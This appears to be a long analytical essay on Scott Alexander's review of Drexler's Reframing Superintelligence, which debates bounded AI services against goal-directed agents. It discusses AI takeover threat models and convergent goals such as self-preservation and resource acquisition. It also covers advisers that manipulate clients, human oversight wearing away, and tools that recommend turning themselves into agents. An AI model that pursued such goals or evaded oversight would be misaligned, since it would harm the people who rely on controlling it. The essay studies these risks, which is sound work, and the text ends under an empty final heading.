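# Scott Alexander's review of Reframing Superintelligence and the question of AI services versus agents

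## Drexler's services model of advanced AI

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. K. Eric Drexler is an engineer who has been known since the 1980s for his work on nanotechnology and later joined Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In January 2019, Drexler published *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report of about 200 pages on how advanced AI could arrive as a broad collection of services that perform tasks, instead of a single self-directed agent. Alexander reviewed it on 27 August 2019 in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*. He found the idea persuasive but did not see why developers would stop at services if agents worked better.

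### Bostrom's superintelligent agent

Much of the writing on AI risk in the 2010s took its picture of advanced AI from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the institute where Drexler worked. In this picture, a machine that does AI research better than people do improves its own design. The improved version is even better at AI research, so the process repeats, and the machine's abilities soon exceed everyone else's. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in the 1960s and named it an "intelligence explosion". Drexler calls such a machine an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, meaning a single, self-modifying AI with general abilities that pursues open-ended goals in the world.

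Two claims make the picture alarming. The first, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly capable system may not have good intentions. The second is that some aims, called convergent instrumental goals, help with almost any long-term goal. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals intact, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Drexler illustrates the point with an example that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave around 1990. A machine built only to play the best possible chess could serve that goal by converting every resource within reach into chess-playing hardware. It would be dangerous even without any hostility to people, because they and their resources would stand in its way.

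### Tools and oracles

Before Drexler, Holden Karnofsky had asked whether advanced AI has to be an agent. In 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group that worked on making AGI agents safe. Karnofsky thought the group had overlooked tool AI, meaning systems that work out and display the best options but leave people to act on them. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

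Karnofsky described both tools and agents as working in two steps, the first of which is the same: they calculate from their data which action would maximize some quantity. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and other options that scored well, while an agent executes the action. If programmers can separate these steps, they can choose which second step to write. IBM's Watson answered questions aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have displayed its candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky inferred that a tool would have no reason to deceive its user, since neither step instructs it to bring about an outcome.

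An oracle is a different proposal from Drexler's services. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Writers on the subject usually picture an agent with its own goals that its makers must keep confined to a question-and-answer channel. Bostrom's book uses the word more loosely. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, an oracle could be either a tool without agency or a rational agent restricted to answering questions.

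Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, objected in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the display step is harder than it sounds. A program that explains a complicated plan has to select an explanation, and whatever standard it selects by can go wrong, for instance by rewarding explanations that steer the user. Drexler's report contains a partial answer. Let *p* be the probability that a client follows a piece of advice and *U* the value of the outcome. An adviser optimized for good results maximizes

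*p* × E[*U* | followed] + (1 − *p*) × E[*U* | not followed],

and whenever following the advice has the higher expected value, it can raise its score by pushing *p* up, through persuasion or a slanted account of the risks. An adviser optimized only for E[*U* | followed] gains nothing that way, because *p* has dropped out of the objective. This removes one motive for manipulation. It does not ensure that the client understands the advice, and Drexler warns that competition for customers may still favour advisers that tell people what they like to hear.

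### From single services to general intelligence

Drexler classifies AI systems by whether they perform tasks that end or pursue goals that do not, rather than by whether they display results or act, as Karnofsky did. The basic unit of his model is the service. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a 2019 summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". The client can be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, one component supplies perception and another planning.

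A service does not have to learn while it works. Learning and competence are hard to separate in people, but a developer can train a system, freeze it and release it as fixed software. Drexler's example is again the self-driving car. Thousands of cars send their driving data to a central development process, which trains a better version, tests it and distributes it to the whole fleet, so the cars improve without modifying themselves. Shah thought this overlooked the case that most worries safety researchers, in which a trained system keeps learning or planning after release, perhaps with the help of an external memory.

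Drexler applies the same division of labour to AI research. It consists of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, and none of them requires every human ability. Drexler argues that if advances in AI will let developers gradually automate all human tasks, developers will also be able to automate the parts of AI research that people still do, and in the limit all of them. He could point to early examples from 2017, when researchers used machine learning to find better network architectures and training procedures. People still had to define the space in which each program searched, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

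In Drexler's account, AI progress can speed up without any system rewriting itself, because the feedback loop runs through the whole field. Developers use better algorithms to build better research tools, then use those tools to find better algorithms. Drexler sees no obvious limit to the pace. He also does not think that speed requires giving up control, because basic research produces algorithms and components that need not affect the outside world directly. People could leave the inner loop while still setting its objectives and monitoring its resources and products. They would stay closely involved in building applications, where people's wishes define the task. The argument assumes that all human tasks can be automated, which Drexler adopts as a hypothesis. If that hypothesis holds, an intelligence explosion does not need an AGI agent, though someone might build one anyway.

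Drexler argues that a collection of specialized services can amount to general intelligence, because when no service covers a task, other services can create one that does. Suppose a client wants software for designing a new type of spacecraft and none exists. One service interprets the request and asks for clarification, others propose a design, build the system and test it, and others monitor it in use and upgrade it. If services can do all this for any task, the collection can acquire any ability on demand, even though no single service has every ability. Drexler calls the full model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. "Comprehensive" refers to this capacity to cover any task, and he treats the C in CAIS as equivalent to the G in AGI. Service-creating services come from other service-creating services, a regress that he describes as "loopy, not infinite".

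Drexler argues that such a collection does not amount to one large agent, because a group of rational agents need not behave as though it were maximizing any single goal. A client can have one service propose a plan and a rival service criticize it. Collusion between services becomes harder as they grow more numerous and varied, and harder still if they keep no memory between jobs. A user might still feel that they were dealing with a single general AI, because a complete CAIS would include a service that coordinates all the others behind one seamless interface.

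### The translation example

Drexler's standard example is machine translation. To translate any text well, a system needs to know about chemistry, sport, history and human motives, and developers have good reason to keep adding to that knowledge. Google researchers had already trained one network on twelve language pairs, and sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal representations whichever language they came from. Drexler takes this as a sign that the network represented meaning largely independently of any one language. However much the system knows, its task still ends once it has turned one string of text into another.

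A system with a bounded task, such as translation, has little reason to pursue the convergent instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. Surviving past the end of the text doesn't help a system translate it, and neither does extra hardware if its resources are fixed in advance. Planning for either would use computation that could go into the translation, so training for quality and efficiency tends to remove such planning. Stronger optimization therefore narrows what the system does. Drexler sees this as consistent with Bostrom's own argument, which applies to agents whose final goals concern the future. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have the goal of finishing one paragraph.

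Drexler calls the range of tasks that resemble this example an open question. In the discussion under Shah's summary, the computer scientist Wei Dai raised the harder case of someone asking a planning service for a way to cure cancer. The service stops once it has printed a plan, but the plan could include deceiving the people who might interfere, or worse. Shah replied that the dangerous aims would then be in the plan rather than the service, which should make them easier to find and fix, but admitted having no precise reason for thinking so. In his own discussion of cancer research, Drexler does not rely on a single request. He would divide the work among systems that run experiments, model biology and review proposals, with people directing the programme. This is a sensible way to organize research, but people have to choose it. If someone asks one service for a complete plan instead,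 limiting how long the service runs does not limit what happens when people act on the plan.

### Bounded agents

Drexler's model includes AIs that act as well as AIs that answer questions. He counts a bounded agent, an AI that takes actions to complete a limited task and has no goals beyond it, as a service. For example, a car that drives a passenger to an address acts in the physical world at speed, but its task ends on arrival. "People will want AI systems that plan and act in the world," Drexler writes, and he expects people to hand control to AI wherever reaction time decides the result, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading. CAIS would also offer to build such agents as one of its services.

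Drexler's model rules out only the need for AGI agents, which he thinks would add nothing of value that services could not supply. The model is partly a forecast, based on how developers already worked, and partly advice to keep working that way because it is safer. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents.

### The risks Drexler admits

Reframing Superintelligence includes a section titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". One risk is misuse. Services can be used for good or bad purposes, so better ones would strengthen criminals and hostile states along with everyone else, though they could also help detect and stop misuse. Services can also do harm without bad intent, since one that is useful to one person may eliminate another's job or reduce their privacy. Drexler separately discusses products that harm the people who welcome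 them. Companies were already using AI to make games more addictive and to tailor messages to an audience regardless of truth, and he doubts that policy has a ready answer, because the victims are willing customers.

Agents could still arise in two ways. First, services that interact closely might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody designed. Drexler observes that the world economy has no will, yet many local incentives combine to make it pursue all five of Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals. He asks for more research on when a network of AI services would turn into something riskier. Second, people might build agents deliberately. A collection of services that can build any AI system can build an AGI agent, and Drexler thinks this will probably happen unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people want one. He singles out systems that people might set to maximize money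 as an especially difficult problem.

He hopes that very capable services will exist first and that defenders will have used them to prepare. Wei Dai doubted there would be time for this, since anyone in a hurry could assemble an AGI agent from the same services as soon as they became available. Shah replied that, on Drexler's view, such an agent would not be much more capable than the services around it, so building one quickly would not be enough to take over the world.

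## What Alexander's review said and what it left open

Alexander wanted to read Drexler partly because research on AI risk had become harder to follow. He writes in *Book Review* that the field had moved away from the general reader and towards dense technical papers since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. He sums up Drexler's report with a question: what if future AI "looks a lot like current AI, but better?"

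### Translators, cars and cranes

Alexander's main example is Google Translate. A superintelligent version might know hundreds of languages and handle puns that span several of them, but it would still be a translation app, with no desire to take over the world or even to get better at translating. He imagines many such services arriving before any superintelligent agent, including some that design rockets, some that write books to a reader's taste and some that run presidential campaigns. The campaign service could not design a rocket, just as Photoshop cannot run a spreadsheet.

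Alexander compares AI with physical machines to explain why developers would keep these abilities apart. The human body can run, lift and fight because evolution had to fit all three into one body. Engineers could build the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each outperforms the body at its own job. Evolution also put writing, invention and strategy into one mind, with goals and drives attached. Alexander thinks people who expect the same of AI are mostly anthropomorphizing. In 2019, Google Translate and AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, were separate AIs.

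Drexler similarly compares race cars with buses. A race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record, because optimizing a machine for one job removes whatever that job does not need. The pressure for efficiency that makes a translation system unlikely to plan for its own survival would also make it unlikely to learn to steer a car. Drexler also saw little to gain from training one system on very different tasks, since researchers were struggling to transfer learning even between similar games. Both comparisons therefore depend on a fact about training methods that could change. If one training run produced many abilities more cheaply than many separate runs, developers would have less reason to keep those abilities in separate systems.

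### Services as a defence

Alexander considers defence against rogue agents the most important use of superintelligent services. Some services could detect an agent causing trouble, others could plan how to stop it, and military research services could design weapons to fight it.

Drexler describes preparing for dangerous agents before any exist, by having AI systems compete as attackers and defenders in simulations. The simulations would make generous assumptions about what attackers could physically do, but would give defenders far greater resources. People would then deploy the defences that had held up, alongside continuing physical surveillance. Drexler points out that, by Bostrom's definition, an agent has a "superpower" only if its ability in some area far exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. In a well-prepared world, an agent could therefore be superintelligent and still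 lack any superpower.

Drexler is more cautious than Alexander about weapons. He wants purely defensive security services, because weapons meant for defence can usually also be used to attack, which drives arms races. He sets aside the politics of getting anyone to agree to such a system. The plan also works only if services become superintelligent before a hostile agent does.

### Clicks and other measurable goals

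Alexander considers the remaining dangers of AI services relatively mild, such as bugs that cause a plane crash, or misuse by criminals and enemy militaries. He adds a worry from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, that AI will be better at meeting measurable goals, such as getting clicks on a site, than vague ones, such as giving the site's users something of real value. Better AI would then help whoever pursues measurable goals more than it helps people who just want to live well. Alexander describes Christiano's remedy as research to make AI as good at vague social goals as it will naturally be at raising profits.

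Christiano had published a version of this argument in March 2019 in *What failure looks like*. He warned that machine learning would increase people's ability to "get what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. For example, a police force might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing any. The argument applies to agents as much as to services. Replying to a later post, *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, he wrote that he didn't think he had said anything "about narrowness or agency".

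Alexander says that Drexler does not specifically discuss this problem, but parts of the report come close to doing so. Besides warning about advisers that tell people what they like to hear, Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it partly to prolong conversations. Drexler's remedy is to train models on news, fiction, law and philosophy until they can predict what people would approve of, then use them to check other systems' plans. He concedes that approval may be fairly easy to define for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks that broadly affect human affairs. The remedy therefore works best where goals are already clear, so it leaves Christiano's problem largely unsolved.

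### Who does the AI research

Alexander's review differs from the report on how services improve. He writes that services "would not self-improve". Developers could build several services to help with AI research, but human researchers would still have to apply the results and build something new. He says that automating all of the research might be possible in theory, but would be a "weird idiosyncratic project" and nobody's first choice.

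Drexler agrees that no service has to rewrite itself and that human insight would matter for some time. But he calls automated AI research the "most direct path" to an intelligence explosion, and near-complete automation "a natural consequence" of taking advanced AI seriously. Alexander may have meant only that nobody would put all this research into one self-improving machine, and Drexler also considers that pointless. As written, though, the review dismisses the development Drexler most expects.

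Automation makes a world of services less calm than the one Alexander describes. Drexler expects ordinary AI risks, such as failures, abuse and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than people think and perhaps to be more acute. Automation also makes the defence against rogue agents more plausible, because an agent that rewrote itself could overtake services that improved only as fast as human researchers could work.

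Developers would have a strong reason to build a self-improving agent if nothing else could do AI research at machine speed. Drexler replies that services could do it just as fast, which would weaken that reason. Alexander leaves this reply out, which may be part of the reason he later cannot see why Drexler expects so little pressure to build agents.

### One interface, many services

Alexander also describes the services as more separate than Drexler does. His Photoshop comparison suggests a set of unconnected products. Drexler expects the structure of complex services to be "neither atomized nor monolithic", with some services coordinating others and, eventually, a single interface to all of them.

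Drexler's plan for an engineering design system shows how this could work. One component turns a conversation with the client into an informal description of what they want. Another turns that description into a technical specification. The core of the system then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. A shared library keeps useful designs for later projects. The client sees only a system that discusses the request and proposes designs.

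The car, crane and gun still illustrate how developers might build the parts, but they do not show that users would deal with separate machines. Alexander's translator seems harmless because it plainly does only one thing. A coordinator can call on every other service, so its safety has to come from limits on each job, including what resources it may use, when it ends and who approves the result.

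### Tasks with few past examples

In the second part of the review, Alexander describes three questions that still confuse him. One is about tasks with few past examples to learn from, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People handle such tasks with common sense, which he thinks comes from understanding thousands of subjects, "from gardening to ballistics". Drexler agrees that AI will need similar breadth, and that this may take new kinds of systems that model much of the world and learn as they go. Drexler still calls such systems services, and Alexander asks whether that is right.

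Drexler answers with his translation example, in which an AI uses broad knowledge for a task that still has an end. He also argues that quality matters more than speed in strategic planning, so an AI capable of making excellent decisions could instead suggest excellent options for people to choose from. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for an immediate counterstrike. People could likewise approve an AI's plan in advance, including its emergency responses. By this reasoning, an AI that plans nuclear strategy would be a service, however general its reasoning abilities.

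Drexler therefore shows that a general reasoner can have a bounded job, but not how anyone would train such a reasoner. Google trained its translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and those pairs largely defined the task. Alexander was asking about tasks for which no such data exist. Learning on the job adds another difficulty, because the system is no longer the same one its developers tested. Drexler would keep what a system learns during a job separate from its lasting memory, so that developers can reset the system afterwards. This offers more protection when jobs are short than when one runs for months.

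### Training services or agents

The review also leaves open whether agents are easier to train than services. Developers who want a general reasoner might train it in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo learned by playing against itself. Alexander observes that this resembles human evolution and might produce similar drives. If so, agents could arrive before services, either because developers see no problem with building agents or because they do not realize they have built them.

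Drexler finds it plausible that general learning ability requires humanlike experience. He describes recent systems with a simple form of curiosity, which sought out new experiences, and others with a simple form of imagination, which built a model of their world and used it to plan. He argues that training systems this way yields humanlike skills without humanlike goals, because learning any number of limited tasks does not naturally give a system a life goal, and the rewards that shaped it in training play no role once it is in use.

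He also has a fallback in case training produces an opaque agent with unknown aims. Instead of using the agent directly, developers would make many varied systems compete to produce the most compact program that can still learn a wide range of tasks, such as translation, robot control and theorem proving. A program that compact would lose almost all specific knowledge of the world, including anything it could use to form dangerous plans. Developers could then train new services from it.

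These arguments do not establish which kind of system is easier to train. Drexler reasons from the limits of the tasks and offers no experiment to show that agent-like drives fail to appear, whereas Alexander is worried about drives that nobody intended. Developers can use the fallback without understanding the agent, but a developer who mistakes an agent for a service may see no need to. Drexler does warn that humanlike learning brings "unique risks", but the ones he names come from what such systems could do in industry, war and politics, not from drives they might acquire.

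### Choosing what to look at

Alexander also asks whether good thinking can be separated from choosing what to look at and pursue. People and animals direct even their senses towards whatever serves their goals. People also decide which books to read, whose advice to seek and which part of a problem to tackle first. By 2019, AI systems had solved very difficult problems without making such choices in an agent-like way. He wonders whether that can continue, or whether systems that do make them will eventually do better.

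Drexler's model allows a service to choose its own sources, because the choice is part of a bounded task. But his efficiency argument is weaker for research than for translation. A translator that plans for its own survival wastes computation, whereas looking for better data and tools helps a research system do its job, so training for results would encourage it. Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals includes better tools and more resources, and a research system would have a reason to seek both until its task ended.

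### The paperclip example

Alexander thinks Drexler's basic insight is that Bostrom's agents would have to be very different from existing AI. He illustrates this with the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that pursues its goal of making paperclips at the expense of everything else. A version built with 2019 methods would train on gigabytes of data about how people had tried to get paperclips, and learn to predict what works. It would run on the hardware it had and could not move to anything better. It might understand past successes and failures better than anyone, but it could not go far beyond them to a completely new strategy. A person would then review its proposals and use them to make paperclips "10% more effectively", a figure meant only as an illustration.

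Alexander infers that because this system is less effective than Bostrom's agent, there will eventually be pressure to build the agent. He adds that Drexler disagrees, "but I don't understand why".

The example gives this inference little support, because it compares a service built with 2019 methods to an agent built with methods that nobody had. Drexler compares them at the same level of technology and argues that any advance that could produce the agent could more easily produce a full range of services. The fair comparison is between an agent and a superintelligent collection of services that can also invent new strategies. The agent might still have an advantage, for instance because it doesn't have to wait for a human to check its plans, but the paperclip example does not test this. Alexander then considers stronger services, saying that if existing kinds of AI can be extended to superintelligence,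 they would offer a way to deal with hostile agents.

### Forerunners and pushback

By the end of the review, Drexler's ideas seemed like common sense to Alexander. This worried him, because he had thought of none of them when he read Bostrom in 2014. When he had asked readers for earlier discussions, many mentioned the economist Robin Hanson, who expected many AIs rather than one dominant system. Alexander thought this matched Drexler's ecosystem of services, but wrote in the comments under *Book Review* that he did not see Hanson arguing that the small AIs wouldn't be agents. Other readers mentioned tool AI, which Karnofsky had discussed in 2012. Alexander concluded that combining Hanson's view with tool AI gives more or less Drexler's thesis, "minus some polish".

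That combination leaves out automated AI research, which is how Drexler expects services to reach superintelligence without a self-improving agent. It also leaves out bounded agents, since people do the acting when they use Karnofsky's tools.

Alexander suspected he had missed the idea earlier because he had focused too much on oracles or had known too few real AI systems to make the arguments concrete. Other people he showed the post to disagreed with it. They thought Bostrom was still right and superintelligent agents were more likely than superintelligent services. Many pointed him to essays by the pseudonymous writer Gwern and by Yudkowsky on whether tool AIs would stay tools. Alexander said he should probably reread both, along with Drexler's counterarguments, and that for now he did not "have much of a conclusion either way".

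## Would developers build agents if services sufficed?

Drexler expects little pressure to build an AGI agent because buyers pay for results, and he thinks services can deliver every result such an agent could. People would value an advanced AI for driving a car, caring for a patient, disarming an opponent or proving a theorem. They would compare suppliers on the quality and reliability of the work and the time, money and effort it takes. None of these criteria favours a single self-directed system for its own sake.

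### What an AGI agent would add

Drexler answers two arguments that AGI agents are more or less unavoidable. The first is that self-improving AI will produce them almost automatically, but his account of automated research doesn't require self-improving AI. The second is that AGI agents would be so valuable that developers could not resist building them. Drexler replies that no single job needs every ability and that some services can create other services, so a customer only needs a supplier who can add a missing ability on request.

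An AGI agent that designed spacecraft would still have to interpret the request, generate designs and test them, even if these steps were hidden inside one system. Drexler argues that combining them also makes the engineering harder, because developers would have to fit every ability, and the means of creating new ones, into a system that changes as it runs. He thinks this requires conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services grow out of existing practice. Developers would also find it harder to test one part separately or replace it with a competitor's, and they would have to find one overall goal that motivates all the useful tasks and nothing else.

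Part of this argument is true by definition. If comprehensive services cover every task, an AGI agent cannot do any task that they can't, and Drexler says that anyone who disagrees has misunderstood the model or rejected it. The definition does not settle whether services or agents would be faster or cheaper. A reader called Erusian made a related point in the comments on *Book Review*. Inventors had built steam engines since Roman times, but the engines spread only after Thomas Savery sold one that was worth its cost to mine owners. By the same reasoning, an agent has to be more profitable than the existing alternative, a human using a tool.

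This argument concerns commercial and military demand, so it is consistent with Drexler's expectation that someone will build an AGI agent unless people actively prevent it. He names scientific curiosity and long-standing ambition as separate motives. Another reader, Viper23, expressed a motive that a cheaper service would not satisfy, writing that people must build agents because humans are fragile and intelligence might otherwise disappear with the next large asteroid.

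### The cost of waiting for a person

Alexander's critics had recommended Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will win because they are faster. The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps come to take up most of the time.

Suppose a job takes 50 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human approval. If the machine becomes *s* times faster, the job takes

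10 + 50/*s* minutes.

A machine ten times faster cuts the job from 60 minutes to 15, but approval still takes 10 of those minutes, so no faster machine can bring the total below 10. The faster machine also increases the benefit of skipping approval, which would have saved a sixth of the time before but would now make the job three times as fast. Gwern infers that owners may eventually prefer an AI that doesn't have to wait for anyone, even if it is worse in other respects.

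Gwern's main example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the process more than twice as fast. Drexler agrees that people will hand over tactical decisions such as trading, but he thinks they have time to make strategic ones themselves. Even in an emergency, he thinks, a leader could quickly choose from a menu of excellent options. He expects that events will rarely demand a superhumanly fast change of strategy. He also expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, since giving up more of it would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

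In the example above, Drexler's solution amounts to approving a set of rules instead of each job. If the owner approves 100 jobs one at a time, the faster machine takes 1,500 minutes to finish them. If the owner approves rules for all 100 in a single ten-minute sitting, it takes 510 minutes, compared with 500 with no approval at all. The owner gets nearly all the speed and still decides what the machine is for. But nobody checks each result before it takes effect, so the machine has become a bounded agent.

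The history of advanced chess, in which people and programs play as a team, is evidence against relying on people to choose among good options. As Gwern tells it, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players chose from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse. People now mostly help by preparing opening moves.

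Drexler wants strategists to do what those chess players did in the middle period. But chess has one agreed goal, whereas he has in mind decisions with ambiguous criteria, where people must weigh benefits and drawbacks that do not reduce to a single score. The chess example is therefore most relevant to work where success is easy to measure, such as trading.

People may also lose control gradually, without deciding to give it up. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to find enough people to oversee its drones, and signs that the pressure of operations was leading those people to approve decisions without scrutiny. A reader called Brassfjord imagined the same process with a personal assistant that starts by booking a restaurant, then orders the meal, and eventually does the owner's shopping and pays the bills. Each step saves time, so the owner can end up with something close to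 an AGI agent without having wanted one.

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Drexler replies that human oversight is often part of what the customer is buying. Someone who commissions a design has to say what they want, and the law often requires people to oversee medical research. This makes human approval worth paying for in such work, but gives little protection against the pressure to use agents where customers care only about the result.

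### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A tool learns from whatever data its developers supply, while an agent can choose which data to learn from, how much computation to spend on each problem and which experiment to run next.

For example, suppose a system must find a cut-off point on a line, and can learn only whether a given point lies to the left or right of it. If it tests random points, it needs about a thousand answers to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth of the line's length. If it chooses each point to halve the remaining range, it needs ten. More generally, choosing points this way reduces the number of answers needed for an error of *ε* from the order of 1/*ε* to the order of log(1/*ε*).

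The advantage can be larger in physical tasks. Gwern points out that a record of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system limited to that record could not learn to grip anything, while one that can adjust its movements and try again can improve. Similarly, AlphaGo first learned by predicting human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

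Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can stop acting and just give answers if acting does not help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and looks far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the drawbacks. Gwern also concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train. Since the proof compares what the two could eventually achieve, a developer with a limited budget might still do better with a tool. Eli, a reader commenting under *Book Review*, stressed that estimating consequences many steps ahead, as an agent must, takes far more data and computation than making a single prediction.

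The computer scientist Boaz Barak later replied to Gwern that tools and agents suit different tasks more than they compete. Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he thinks training a model to predict fixed data is a very efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. In his view, nearly all the computation used to make OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 went into training such a predictor, and a small addition then made it a useful chatbot.

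If Barak is right, an agent can get most of its intelligence from a component that does not act. This would weaken Gwern's claim that intelligence depends on agency. But it would not reduce the demand for agents, because a good predictor also makes it easier to build an agent on top of it.

### Plans that call for an agent

The critics also recommended a post by Yudkowsky. It appears to be *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, since a reader called Reasoner described it as mostly a defence of Yudkowsky's research group. The post warns that a program must choose how to explain a complicated plan. If the explanation does not let a person judge the plan, ten minutes of human approval adds little safety, and the owner has less reason to require it.

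Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who had written about oracles, makes a more direct argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best way to reach a goal with their resources, which include the AI itself. The AI may be more capable than anything else they own, so for almost any goal, the best plan might be to turn it into an agent that pursues that goal. This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan could be a complicated scheme with this side effect, or it could lead people to consult the tool so often that they end up always following its advice.

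A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a tool instructed to do a limited task and stop would not create an agent that never stops. The reply was that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, even if carrying out the plan would create an agent. Someone defending Armstrong's argument conceded that it was certain only in a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalized.

Armstrong's argument also assumes that an agent would do the job better than services, which Drexler denies. If services were just as good, a competent planner would have no reason to recommend an agent. Armstrong therefore describes another way agents could arise, but gives no independent reason to think they would perform better.

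A reader called Briefling thought it would be easy to convert a service into an agent. A service good enough to run a presidential campaign could also answer questions about itself, so someone could keep asking what it would do if it were trying to take over the world, and then do what it said. Another reader, Doctor Mist, added that in an arms race, a service might correctly advise its owner to let it improve without approving each step. In both cases a person decides to create the agent, so the outcome depends on how many people have a reason to.

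### Whether anyone would wait

A reader called viVI_IViv quoted the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who argued in 2011 that specialized machines would easily beat a general intelligence in the marketplace. Shah drew the opposite lesson from deep learning, where developers had got better results by training a system end to end, from raw input to final output, than by designing its parts separately. End-to-end training had already won out in vision and language, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computation, but thought a single AGI agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

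Drexler considers end-to-end training powerful but limited in scope, and thinks developers can best produce broad abilities by combining focused ones. Shah's examples compare ways of building a system for one kind of task, so they do not show that one system trained on everything would beat a collection of systems, each trained end to end on its own task. A reader called pontifex noted, however, that AIs for classifying images and text already had very similar designs. Progress on specialized services would therefore also help anyone who wanted to build an agent.

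Drexler's plan to prepare defences works only if nobody builds an AGI agent first. Wei Dai doubted that everyone would wait, and pointed out that someone might hurry to build one to take over the world, even if such an agent had no commercial advantage.

Shah replied that the agent would have little advantage over existing services. Wei Dai was not satisfied and asked why, in that case, Drexler discussed special defences at length, since ordinary police and armies could use the same services. Wei Dai guessed that Drexler expected AGI agents to be delayed because they would require conceptual breakthroughs. Shah thought Drexler was mainly responding to people, including Shah, who kept arguing that end-to-end training would make agents superior.

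Shah offered one reason to expect a delay. Existing techniques produced systems that optimized over a limited period, and it was unclear how to use them for very long-term planning. Wei Dai replied that comprehensive services would need breakthroughs too, and that Drexler's model included long-term strategic planners, which someone could use as a component of an agent. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that agents would be harder to build, but could not fully explain it. One possible reason was that machine learning was good at learning tasks but bad at explicit reasoning. Shah eventually agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

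Wei Dai also worried, and Shah agreed, that the services most important for safety might depend on many others and so arrive after people already had access to the simpler ones. This is a serious problem for the plan, because Drexler's incentive argument could be right about almost every company and still not guarantee any time to prepare, since a single determined group could cut that time short.

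### Two meanings of "agent"

Much of the dispute comes from treating bounded agents and AGI agents as the same thing. Gwern compares agents with tools that only give answers, and describes Drexler as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. But Drexler's services include AIs that act. Gwern writes that people want to reach their destination without driving, not to get good directions. A self-driving car would give them that, and it is one of Drexler's standard examples of a service. A system that chooses its own experiments within a limited task also counts as a service. Gwern's evidence is therefore stronger against Karnofsky's proposal to leave all the acting to people than against Drexler.

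The distinction is harder to apply to jobs that have no natural end. Gwern says that investors really want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than stock tips. In the comments under *Book Review*, Gwern also pointed to YouTube's recommendation system, which Google's researchers had retrained to keep people watching over the long term. They used reinforcement learning, a method based on trial, error and reward. Views across the site rose by nearly 1 percent, which was worth a great deal of advertising revenue at YouTube's scale.

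Reasoner replied that commercial uses of reinforcement learning were still rare, and that using it did not turn a system into an AGI agent. For example, a program that controls a data centre's ventilation can learn from past records and then follow a fixed policy. Its developers would have no reason to include its off switch in the training, so it would not learn to protect itself. This is a good answer for ventilation, and YouTube's system also lacks the general abilities of an AGI agent. But YouTube's case shows that a company will train a system to plan further ahead for a fairly small gain.

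An owner can turn an endless job into a series of bounded ones, for example by giving a trading system a fixed sum and a closing date. But if this quarter's trades affect next quarter's profits, a system that plans beyond the closing date will earn more. Competing owners then have a reason to keep moving the date back. Drexler's argument that efficient training removes long-term planning does not apply here, because the job now includes long-term planning.

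For AGI agents to be commercially attractive, a single system with general abilities would have to outperform a collection of services, and owners would have to profit from giving it open-ended goals. Shah's argument about end-to-end training supports the first condition, which Drexler rejects. Gwern's money pump supports the second. Drexler does not claim that the market would prevent owners from setting such goals, and he specifically warns about money-maximizing systems.

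## The question after language-model agents

Alexander returned to Drexler's argument in January 2022, when he wrote about a debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI. Drexler's case for tools over agents had convinced him when he first read it, but he wrote that Yudkowsky's reply "has unconvinced me".

### Alexander changes his mind

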